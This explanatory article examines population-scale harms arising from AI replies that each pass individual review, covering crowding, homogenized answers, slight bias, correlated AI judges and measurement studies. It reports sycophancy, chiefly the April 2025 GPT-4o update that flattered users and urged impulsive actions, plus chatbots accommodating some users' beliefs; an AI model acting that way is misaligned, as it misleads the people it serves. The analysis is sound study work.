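# Population-scale harms from individually acceptable AI outputs

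## What are population-scale harms from acceptable outputs?

A population-scale harm is a harm that appears only in the combined effect of many AI answers, each of which a careful reviewer would pass. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each answer a very large number of people. For example, a quiet beach with forty parking spaces is a sensible recommendation for one family, but if an assistant recommends it to twenty thousand families on the same morning, the coast road jams. Most safety work on these assistants concerns whether a single answer is true, helps somebody build a weapon, or misleads the person who asked.

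An output here means one reply to one request, such as an essay, a recommendation, a number or some code. Per-output review judges whether one reply, or one conversation, is acceptable by itself. The reviewer can be a human rater or a second model that applies written rules. The reviewer may know a lot about the subject and the person asking, but does not see what the assistant told everyone else.

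A model's replies come from a response policy, the rule by which it answers everyone who sends a given kind of request. The rule can be random. A language model usually draws its words from a probability distribution, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Developers shape the policy through training and standing instructions, mostly without deciding the answer to any particular question.

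A claim of population-scale harm also needs a comparison, because guidebooks crowded beaches and newspapers had political leanings long before chatbots existed. The claim means that people as a whole fare worse under this response policy than they would under a different one, or with no assistant at all. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. An assistant that spreads visitors over five beaches may cause less crowding than last year's guidebook did, but more than a different response policy would.

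### The scale of use

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reports 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) by the marketing agency Momentic. OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, has said that ChatGPT gets about one search-like query for every five on Google, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), though OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, over time, users return more often and use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks.

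The largest provider's share of this use depends heavily on what is counted. Momentic, using estimates from the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb, gives ChatGPT 56.6% of the 10.68 billion web visits to seven leading assistants in October 2026, with Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7%. Web visits leave out phone apps. The analytics company Graphite counted apps as well, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports its estimate that ChatGPT had over 81% of some 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September.

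For many harms, the population that matters is a country or a town, and each assistant's share of visits varies by country. According to Momentic, ChatGPT gets 62.9% of visits in the United States, while Gemini narrowly leads in Italy. DeepSeek gets 73.2% of visits to the seven assistants in China, but domestic assistants outside the count are larger than DeepSeek there.

A provider's share is also only a rough guide to how many people face the same response policy. It can overstate the number, because one company runs several models at once and a user's history or location can alter the reply. But it can also understate the number, because many businesses build their own products on the same few models, and counts of visits to chatbot sites leave out the use of those products.

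### Four forms

Population-scale harms come in at least four forms.

- Loss of variety: ten thousand applicants ask for help with a college essay, and each gets a good draft about the same kind of childhood setback.
- A small shift in one direction: whenever someone asks about a contested ballot measure, the summary gives the case in favor slightly more room than the case against.
- Many people acting together on a limited resource: twenty thousand families drive to forty parking spaces.
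- Feedback, in which advice alters its own evidence: an assistant describes a shopping street as declining, shoppers go elsewhere, and next year's vacancy figures bear the description out.

The harm arises differently in each case. The essay writers may all be better off than if they had written alone, but admissions officers can no longer tell them apart, and other readers miss out on essays they would have enjoyed but that nobody wrote. With the ballot measure, each reader shifts only a little, but the total shift matters. The beach advice would do no harm if the beach were bigger or the families came on different days. In the shopping street, the number of people acting at any one moment can be small because the loop runs over years, and the assistant would pass an accuracy check because its description came true.

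Real cases will mix these. A beach that fills up collects more reviews, and the reviews feed the next round of recommendations.

### What the term leaves out

People most often confuse population-scale harms from acceptable outputs with rare failures multiplied by many users. If an assistant gives a dangerous drug dose once in ten million replies, a billion users will receive that reply often, and the total damage may be terrible. But anyone who looked at the reply would see what was wrong with it. The same is true of a case in Rachel Thomas and Louisa Bartolo's *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022). After American unemployment programs began using the facial identification service ID.me, the number of recipients fell by 40% in three weeks. Some of those who dropped out were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many had a rightful claim. One man, Bill Baine, went months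 without benefits because the software failed to recognize his face. Thomas and Bartolo rightly count the lost trust and added poverty as harms to society, but their notion of harm is wider than the one here because it includes plain errors in individual cases, such as Baine's.

Population-scale harms also differ from harmful outputs that a reviewer missed. A reviewer might miss a harmful reply because they were tired, the rules had a gap, or the reply contained a subtle falsehood, but a better reviewer would catch it. In a population-scale harm, each reply is acceptable, so even an infinitely patient reviewer would be right to pass it.

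Deliberate influence campaigns come closer. Someone uses an assistant to write thousands of posts and pushes them at an audience under false names, and each post may look innocent alone. What separates a campaign from the ballot-measure example is the source of the coordination. A campaign has an operator, with accounts and payments that an investigator can trace, and a provider can ban the operator. When a lean comes out of training, there is nobody to ban. (If a developer tilted the policy on purpose, the statistics of the replies could look just as they would after an accident. Only the question of blame would get easier.)

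Some advice about antibiotics is hard to classify as a population-scale harm from acceptable outputs, because the advice may not be acceptable under medical guidelines. Suppose someone four days into a sinus infection asks whether to request antibiotics from a doctor, and the assistant replies that it is reasonable to ask. The answer may be fine for that patient, since the drug might help slightly and the risks are small. Across millions of patients, though, the extra prescriptions breed resistant bacteria. Doctors have known about resistance for decades, and their guidelines for individual consultations already account for this collective harm. A reviewer who applies those guidelines may well fail the reply, which would make it an individually harmful output that a laxer reviewer missed.

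So whether the case counts as a harm from acceptable outputs depends on the standard in force. That is untidy but seems right, because people can sometimes turn a collective harm into a rule for single replies once somebody has found and measured it. This works for antibiotics, where the rule is for everybody to use fewer. It does not work for beach recommendations, because any of ten beaches is a fine answer as long as other people hear about the other nine, and nobody can tell from one reply whether they did.

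### How harmless acts add up

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the underlying puzzle in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each victim wired to a machine. Each torturer presses a button that turns up every machine by one step, which is too small for any victim to feel. After a thousand presses, every victim is in severe pain, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

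Parfit thought the torturers were plainly acting wrongly and looked for the mistakes in their defense. One is to consider only the effects of the single act. An act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Another is to treat an effect as morally irrelevant because nobody can perceive it. Dismissing the slight lean on the ballot measure would be a good example of this second mistake. The college essays have to be explained by the point about sets of acts, because each reply may have no bad effect on its recipient, perceptible or not.

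In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan tried to assess individual acts without appealing to sets of acts. He asked why anyone should refuse to buy a factory-farmed chicken when one purchase almost certainly changes nothing. Suppose the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders a new crate after every 25 sales. Then 24 purchases in 25 have no effect on the farm, and one triggers an order for 25 chickens. A buyer who doesn't know which purchase is the trigger has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens' worth of suffering. The expected harm is one chicken's worth of suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

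Kagan argued that Parfit's torture machines work the same way. If we ask the victim after each step how bad the pain is, the answer is mild at the start and dreadful at the end, so it has to change at some step, and that step makes a perceptible difference. On this view, no harm is made up wholly of imperceptible steps, because at least one step triggers a perceptible change, though nobody knows which.

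Julia Nefsky's reply, "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011), rejects the argument. A person may describe the same pain differently on two occasions, so a changed report does not prove that the pain changed. Words like "worse" are vague, and a large difference between the ends of a series does not guarantee a felt difference between any two adjacent steps. Even where a trigger exists, the expected harm of one more act may be too small to matter, because it depends on how likely the act is to hit the trigger and on what happens when it does. Nefsky seems to have the stronger argument about imperceptible steps, but Kagan's arithmetic fits crowding well, since parking spaces do run out at a definite car.

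Assigning each beach recommendation its share of the expected traffic jam, though possible in principle, would not fix per-output review. To calculate that share, the reviewer would have to know how many other people are getting the same recommendation that morning, and per-output review leaves that information out.

Most of this dispute does not apply to the developer. Parfit compared the harmless torturers with an earlier arrangement, the Bad Old Days, in which each torturer had one victim and turned that victim's switch a thousand times. The victim could not perceive any single turn then either, but nobody would think this excused the torturer, who was responsible for the whole series. A developer that sets a response policy is in much the same position, except that one training decision affects every reply of a given kind, across all users. The developer cannot claim that its contribution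 was negligible, because it is responsible for the combined effect of those replies.

The remaining question for the developer is what it knew. Unlike the torturers, who know what their buttons do, a developer may not know that its model favors one beach or one side of a ballot measure. The moral question is then how hard it should have looked. The older puzzle still applies to the driver deciding whether to join the queue and to the small firm that adopts the same model as its competitors. It also applies in part when several developers' models lean the same way, because each developer can point out that the harm would have happened without it. A provider with more than half of all use would have difficulty making that argument.

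### Small shifts in large populations

Whether these harms deserve attention alongside spectacular failures depends partly on how many people they affect. In "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations" (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Down's syndrome was one of his examples. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, yet mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies, because they had so many babies overall, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13% of them. Rose concluded that slightly lowering the risk of a whole population can do more good than treating the people in greatest danger, even though hardly anyone who takes part will notice a benefit.

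The same reasoning applies to damage. Suppose that household debt, suitably scaled, follows a bell curve, and that families more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of them, are in serious trouble. If an assistant's advice on borrowing raises every family's scaled debt by a tenth of a standard deviation, few families would notice, but the share in trouble would rise to about 2.9%. Among 100 million families, that is roughly 600,000 more. To do as much damage through outright blunders, the assistant would have to put about one family in 170 into serious trouble, and a developer would probably hear about a fault that common within days.

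This example assumes that the advice influences people, that the influence lasts, and that it reaches everybody. These are empirical questions, and the answers vary considerably by domain. A small, uniform shift can also be beneficial. An assistant that made everyone slightly more likely to get a blood pressure check would do a great deal of good. Calling a shift harmful therefore requires an argument that its direction is bad. That argument is easy enough to make about debt but much harder to make about opinions on a ballot measure, where people disagree about what an even-handed summary would look like.

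### Injuries that only statistics can prove

Pollution is a precedent for harm that accumulates from small releases. In a comparison Thomas and Bartolo take from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, a refinery's single discharge may have little effect, but the discharges add up, and a neighbor with asthma can rarely prove what caused it. A plaintiff in an injury case must normally show that the defendant's conduct caused that plaintiff's loss. This may be impossible for harm from a bias in an assistant's replies, even with perfect records.

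Suppose a bank's assistant recommends the more expensive of two accounts to 60,000 customers, when an even-handed assistant would have recommended it to 50,000. Statistics can show that about 10,000 people paid too much, but not which ones. Rerunning a customer's conversation may produce a different recommendation because the replies are partly random, and two equally fair models could disagree about the same customer.

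American courts have faced this problem in toxic chemical cases, where epidemiologists can sometimes attribute a fifth of a town's cancers to a factory but can't identify any patient whose cancer it caused. In 1984 the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed proportionate damages for such cases. The defendant pays for the total harm it caused, and everyone who might be a victim receives a share. The bank would pay for 10,000 people's losses, and each of the 60,000 customers would get a sixth of a full award. The bank would then pay the right total, but it would underpay the real victims and compensate 50,000 people who lost nothing. Courts have been reluctant to adopt proportionate damages on their own authority.

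Legislators can avoid the difficulty by making the use of a biased system a violation in itself and entitling everyone subjected to it to a fixed sum. Illinois has a similar law for companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. If the bias is slight, however, the total payout could far exceed the harm.

None of these devices helps much with the college essays. A class action pools claims that its members already have, and applicants who each received a good draft have none. Addressing that kind of harm would require a new form of liability or a public regulator. The EU's AI Act relies on a regulator and places duties on the providers of the most capable models. Smuha's comparison with EU environmental law suggests that the idea is less unusual than it sounds, since that law already provides ways to show harm to society where a challenge based on one person's rights would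 be difficult.

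## Why can reviewing outputs one at a time not find them?

The argument that per-output review cannot find population-scale harms has three premises.

1. A reviewer scores a request together with its reply.
2. The harm depends on the joint distribution of replies, meaning how likely each combination of replies across all users is, and on what people then do with them.
3. Two systems can earn the same score on every reply while their joint distributions differ.

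One of those systems can therefore do harm while the other does none, and nobody can tell from the scores which is which. Averaging the scores, looking at the worst ones or hiring more reviewers doesn't help, because any calculation on identical scores gives identical results. The pattern may still be in the transcripts, and someone who counted the replies instead of grading them could well find it.

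### Two clinics

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant one morning which of two clinics to visit, and all of them follow the advice. The clinics are equally good, and each can take 6,000 patients. System A sends everyone to the first clinic, while System B picks a clinic at random for each person, with equal odds. Every reply from both systems passes review, since it names a good clinic. Yet A leaves 4,000 people without a place while the second clinic is empty. Under B, each clinic gets 5,000 patients, give or take a hundred or so, and the chance that either overflows is negligible.

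A tester could catch System A by asking the question twenty times and noticing that the answer never changes. A third system, C, which tosses one coin each morning and sends everyone to the winning clinic, is harder to catch. Any given user has an even chance of hearing about either clinic on any given day, exactly as under B, but under C the chosen clinic turns away 4,000 people every day. A tester who asked once a day for a year would get much the same mixture of answers from both systems, because they differ only in whether different users hear the same answer on the same morning. Something like C could arise without anyone designing it, for example if the assistant searches the web and draws on whichever clinic's page ranks first that day for every reply.

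### How a small correlation adds up

Real systems will often fall somewhere between B and C. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between two users' choices, which is 0 under B and 1 under C. Count a choice as 1 if the person goes to the first clinic and 0 otherwise, so that the average of all the choices is the first clinic's share of patients. If each of N choices has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then the variance of their sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

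σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The part divided by N shrinks toward zero as more people join, but the part with ρ alone stays. If the choices were independent, the average of n of them would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number, which is how many independent choices would swing as much as the correlated ones do:

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For a million users with a correlation of 0.05, this comes to 1,000,000/50,000.95, or about 20. Another million users would barely increase the effective number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

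Any one user would find a correlation of 0.05 very hard to notice. It would arise if a coin toss each morning decided which of two clinics the assistant favored, and the assistant then favored that clinic by about 61 to 39. Two users would get the same answer on 52.5% of mornings, compared with 50% by pure chance. But the favored clinic would receive about 6,120 of the 10,000 patients and have to turn some away nearly every day of the year.

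The formula describes variation around an average, so it does not help with System A, whose answer never varies. Finding a constant bias requires examining the average itself. The formula also assumes the same correlation between every pair of users, although two people who use the same assistant probably get more similar advice than two who use different ones. It also does not give the size of ρ in practice, which researchers have begun to measure for AI trading models.

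*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The same limit applies when developers use language models to grade other models' replies, as they now routinely do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not have raised that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

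A panel that labels shopping products did no better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 across 21 judge configurations, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34). So a second or third AI reviewer will often miss the same bad replies as the first, even on tasks that suit per-output review.

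### What more testing can add

Red teamers play hostile or troubled users to try to provoke bad replies, and when they do this over whole conversations, they can find problems that no single reply reveals. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible reading of events, but over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and the alternatives become harder to consider. A reviewer with the full history might notice this pattern. Li and colleagues warn against calling a system safe for sustained use just because a sample contained no unacceptable replies. They give the same warning about samples of long conversations if reviewers label only the final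 answer in each.

They offer the case as an illustration and have no evidence that assistants commonly behave this way. But some evidence suggests that repeated use changes people. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure and less from personalization.

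Long transcripts help reviewers find harms that build up over one person's use. They do little to reveal the harm in the clinic case, because a red-teamer could talk to System A for a month and never encounter the other 9,999 patients.

Sampling one prompt many times comes closer to finding these harms. A tester who asks the clinic question 1,000 times and counts the answers will catch System A at once, and will also catch System C if all the samples come from the same morning. Detecting small biases takes far larger samples. The tester also has to know how many patients each clinic can take, because sending everyone to the first clinic would be fine if it had 20,000 places.

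A bigger difficulty is that real users word the same question differently, and the assistant may have access to their history. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited chatbots in conversations with vulnerable people and found that the way they responded depended on the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more than with men's, and the companion app Replika gave more advice about outside troubles to users who felt a strong bond with it. A tester working from one blank account would have seen neither difference. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues more generally that isolated outputs and one-off tests cannot fully capture the harms of systems that adapt to their users.

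Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product teams, warns that harms from bias often don't show in individual outputs and may emerge only through patterns across users. Yet few existing measures cover the people using a system. Of the 791 measures for AI ethics reviewed in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), 453 targeted the model and 337 its output, with some counted more than once. Measures of the model can compare many replies, so not all of these test one output at a time.

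### Judging the policy instead of the reply

A defender of review can give up the first premise and have the reviewer ask whether it would be acceptable for the assistant to answer everyone this way, rather than whether this one reply is acceptable. This is a good response, and one developer has written down a version of it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants from Claude, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, on the grounds that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". In one example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender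 in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

The exercise is mostly about senders with different intentions. In the chemicals case, the total harm is the sum of the harm each sender does with the answer, and it would be about the same if the 1,000 people had asked in different years. In the clinics case, the harm of sending one more patient to the first clinic depends on where everyone else went. Claude could still take this into account. A model that imagined 10,000 people asking about clinics might conclude that it should pick a clinic at random for each person.

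Anthropic also notes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company therefore wants Claude to avoid fostering excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". Its constitution for Claude cautions, in discussing whether Claude should ever act on its own initiative, that errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. It also asks Claude to give weight to Anthropic's more specific guidelines, partly because the company can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal.

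With that last point, Anthropic comes close to conceding the argument against per-output review, because a model inside one conversation lacks the necessary information and somebody with a wider view has to supply it. Claude also can't learn how many people are really asking by imagining 1,000 users. These passages describe what Anthropic wants, which may differ from how Claude behaves.

Reviewing a provider's response policy can find harms that reviewing outputs one at a time can't, including System A's. But even a reviewer who knows the policy perfectly lacks several facts that determine whether the policy does harm.

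Even a reviewer who considers all of one provider's users can miss the effect of other providers. Suppose two assistants each have 5,000 of the users and send them all to the first clinic, which has 6,000 places. Each provider's reviewer correctly concludes that 5,000 patients will fit, but together the assistants send 10,000, so 4,000 people are again without a place. Policies, like individual replies, can be acceptable separately and harmful together, and neither company can detect this by studying its own model more closely.

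Harm also depends on when people ask. A policy that swamps a clinic if 10,000 people ask the AI on one morning is harmless if they ask over a month.

The outcome also depends on users, some of whom will ignore the advice while others will phone ahead and switch. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define a conversational policy as a set of rules for what the AI says at each turn, given the conversation so far. They stress that the policy doesn't determine how the conversation goes, because the user helps to produce it. In their example, a researcher assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist steers the exchange toward civility, while the troll opens with an insult and the incivility escalates.

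A provider can get around part of this problem by randomly assigning users to policies and measuring the effect of getting one policy rather than another, with users' reactions included. But the standard analysis assumes that one person's assignment doesn't change another person's outcome, and crowding violates that assumption. Suppose a provider tried System A on 1% of the 10,000 users and left the rest on System B. System A would send those 100 people to the first clinic and all of them would get in, so the trial wouldn't reveal the crowding that System A would cause if everyone used it.

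### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o is a borderline case. The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

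Automated tests of the update, including tests of the model's behavior, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

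These were largely outputs that were harmful on their own, such as replies urging someone to do something rash, and reviewers missed them. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and a test for it might well have stopped the launch. After the rollback, the company began adding one.

The milder replies fit the argument better. A reviewer would be right to pass one slightly overenthusiastic answer about a business plan, but the problem was that the model was like that with nearly everyone. The expert testers had spent a long time with the model and may have been reacting to this general change. If so, they were judging the response policy, but they had only an impression to set against the test results.

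Similarly, the update combined several training changes that OpenAI had found beneficial individually. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up data probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

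OpenAI's A/B tests suggest that statistics on large groups may not be enough by themselves to solve the problem. The tests compared groups of users, which per-output review never does, yet the worse model still did better. They recorded what users liked and how they used the product, and OpenAI later concluded that these signals were too coarse to reveal the sycophancy.

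## How similar are the answers different people get?

Language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, even when they come from different companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used a newer model to search short requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and pick out 26,070 that have many possible good answers, such as a request for a motto. They then gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and described the results for 25 models in detail.

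To compare replies, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

a·b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, the 50 replies that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

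Some replies even shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. In the paper's most prominent example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the replies in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

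### How similar is too similar?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null, the level to expect if models were not converging on the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of replies, mostly to different requests, score between 0.1 and 0.2. They offer this only as a guide to the scale. It would be far too low a null, because replies to the same request can be similar without sharing any ideas. Two advertisements for a phone case, for example, will both mention phones and cases, and both will sound like advertisements.

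In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding baseline from pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas. They identified these pairs on up to 50 of the original prompts, once by clustering the embeddings and once by having a language model label the ideas. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore can't show that two replies make the same point, and the lowest average similarities between models are about what two replies with different ideas would score.

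Some of the effect remains. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as different-idea pairs. But neither team collected answers from people, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining similarity is specific to AI. If 1,250 people wrote metaphors about time, many would presumably choose a river too.

Embeddings also pick up differences that have nothing to do with ideas. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot in which an embedding measure rated the Chinese model Ernie 4.5's content the most unusual, but only because its answers were wordy and formatted differently. When it had to answer in one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) tried to measure how similar AI texts are and concluded that measuring meaning is close to impossible.

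### Counting the answers

Counting what the replies propose avoids much of this trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 more recent models, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons, including glaciers, candles and tides, appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors.

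The effective number of metaphors summarizes such a list. It is the number of equally common metaphors that would show the same variety, and for shares p₁, p₂ and so on it equals

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of metaphors is 2 when two metaphors split the replies evenly, and about 1.4 when the split is 90 to 10. For the 750 replies, it was 6.23.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the two-cluster description is wrong. In their own data, a two-dimensional map like the one Jiang and colleagues drew captures only 25% to 41% of the variation between replies. They also examined 2,150 of the original study's replies, from 43 models, and found the river in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%.

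This corrects the description, but one dominant metaphor leaves less variety than two would. The less common metaphors also came largely from five models that tended to offer several at once. Among the 617 replies that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors fell to 1.86. Two such replies picked at random would both use the river about 72% of the time. However, time is an unusually favorable example for the hivemind claim. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the Internet, time produced the most similar replies within each model.

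Parikh's census asked for one-word answers, which are even easier to count. Parikh sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each, and collected the first answers in July 2026 and the rest in September and October. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. The median share for the most common answer to a request was 58%.

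| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A desert | Sahara | 99% |
| A tree | oak | 95% |
| A flower | rose | 92% |
| A fruit | apple | 83% |
| A painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Any word at all | serendipity | 46% |
| A virtue | honesty | 23% |

The similarity does not depend much on the one-word limit. When Parikh dropped the limit and took the first answer that each reply settled on, oak still had 95% of the answers. Some of the names did change, with van Gogh replacing Picasso as the favorite painter.

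Parikh also compared the models with people, which the embedding studies did not do. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of everyday categories, and 20 of those categories overlap with the census. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. The models also tended to leave out the answers that people give second, such as orange and tomato. Parikh cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creativity tests resembled one another far more than people's did. The time metaphors had no human baseline, but given these results, people's metaphors would probably have varied more than the models' did, though naming fruit is very different from writing.

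Models that avoided the top answer mostly agreed on the next one. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Parikh measured how conventional each model was by the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share among all the other models' answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. An answer that the others give half the time scores 1 bit, and one they give an eighth of the time scores 3. The models' averages ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The large developers' mainstream assistants mostly scored near the low end, so the most widely used assistants tend to be among the more conventional.

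### Facts, advice and taste

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a study in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies consequential questions and recorded 127,918 answers. The models recommended computer science in 90% of answers about what to study. When asked where to put $10,000, they recommended an index fund in 98% of the answers that named anything. They named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked for a book that will change your life. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models mostly gave the same second choice. An independent recount of Collier's data found slightly different figures but the same pattern.

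Agreement between answers is harmless, and usually desirable, when a question has one right answer. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same number. Recommending index funds is close to this case, because a cheap, diversified fund is sound advice for most people with no special circumstances. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) finds that an AI assistant moved investors toward index funds and reduced their losses from poor diversification.

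The book is different, because hundreds of books have changed lives and any one of them is unlikely to suit 73 readers in 100. Computer science falls in between. It is a defensible answer to a stranger, but a good adviser would first ask what the student likes, and ten good advisers who knew the student might still disagree. When good advisers would disagree, near-unanimous answers leave out good options, even though each answer is fine.

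Requests with several good answers are common. After filtering, Jiang and colleagues had about three times as many of these as requests with only one good answer. They counted only short requests in English, which GPT-4o sorted, so the ratio doesn't describe all use.

Collier's models had no memory of the person asking and no standing instructions, and the census also used no standing instructions. Real users often have both. Neely reports that answers changed when the asker gave specific details about their situation, or when the model was given a random number to choose with. Tests that ask questions without this context therefore probably overstate how often two real users get the same advice. They better reflect what happens when people ask briefly and reveal little about themselves.

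### The range of claims

Longer factual replies can also be narrow if they all mention the same few facts, even when each reply is true. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, using templates such as a request for an essay. A language model then split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. They measured the range of claims by the effective number of these groups, using the same formula as for the metaphors.

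Sample size affects comparisons between sources because a larger sample keeps turning up new claims from a source with many rare ones, but adds few from a narrow source. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each source's full range of claims a sample had captured, and trimmed the samples until they were equally complete.

As a baseline, Wright and colleagues took up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic. The search results averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied, but the correct figure from these averages is about 16%.) The researchers consider the gap a minimum because the search samples were less complete than the models' and so understate the variety of the web.

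The gap could be smaller in practice because the baseline includes forty pages, and few people read past the first handful. If most searchers click on the same two or three results, the claims they see may be much less varied than those in the baseline. A wider range is also not always better, since a false claim adds to the count as much as a true one.

Newer models nonetheless generally covered a wider range than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 improved the most. Giving models web pages raised the average effective number from about 940 to about 1,600. But the increase depended on the pages, and topics from the United States gained more than those from many other countries. For five of eight countries, the models' claims also matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the Wikipedia in the local language.

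The census shows no comparable improvement. Parikh finds no overall trend across releases after accounting for whether a model is a company's large or small version. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over time, while Claude did so until its fifth generation and then reversed. Both findings can be true because a model can include more facts in an essay about trees and still answer "oak" when it has to name one. The Copenhagen study also stops at models from 2025, while the census runs to GPT-6.1.

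### Why different models agree

Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and after that they usually reward it for replies preferred by human raters or by models trained to imitate those raters. When somebody asks a question, sampling settings control how much the reply can differ from the most likely words. Any of these steps could reduce variety, but not all of them can explain why different companies' models give the same answer.

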